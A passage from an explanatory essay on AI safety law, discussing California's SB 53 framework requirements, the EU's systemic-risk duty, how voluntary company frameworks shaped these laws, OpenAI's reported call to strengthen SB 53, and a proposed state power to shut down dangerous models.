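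The best way to keep companies from escaping their duties by promising less is to set a legal minimum. SB 53 sets only a weak one. It requires every framework to cover the ten subjects, but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who must be able to stop a release. A company must describe its use of outside testers, for example, but that use could be very limited. The European duty to reduce systemic risks is a real minimum, although regulators still have to decide how much reduction is enough.

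Companies may treat a legal minimum as a target, and rules about a technology that changes every few months will soon be out of date. One way to limit both problems would be to impose large fines for falling below the minimum and small ones for breaking more ambitious promises. Companies would then have less to fear from promising extra safeguards, and people could still hold them to those promises.

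### What voluntary practice gave the law

Voluntary frameworks made these laws easier to write. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. Legislators could require a document that companies were already producing, and companies that had published one couldn't easily call the requirement impossible. The EU's Code of Practice also builds on such frameworks.

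The laws inherited the frameworks' weaknesses as well. Requiring a company to follow a vague document doesn't make the document any less vague.

A company that voluntarily adopts a safeguard has a reason to want a law requiring it of everyone, because then no rival can gain an advantage by dropping it first. This may help explain why OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the state to require shutdown controls and independent audits. It had also just suffered a very public failure, and supporting regulation was a good way to repair its reputation.

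Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations in September. In late November, with less than six weeks left in office, he was considering calling legislators back for a special session on new AI laws. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the proposals would build on a recommendation to let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. SB 53 lets officials fine a company for breaking its promise to stop, but it doesn't let them shut down the model themselves.
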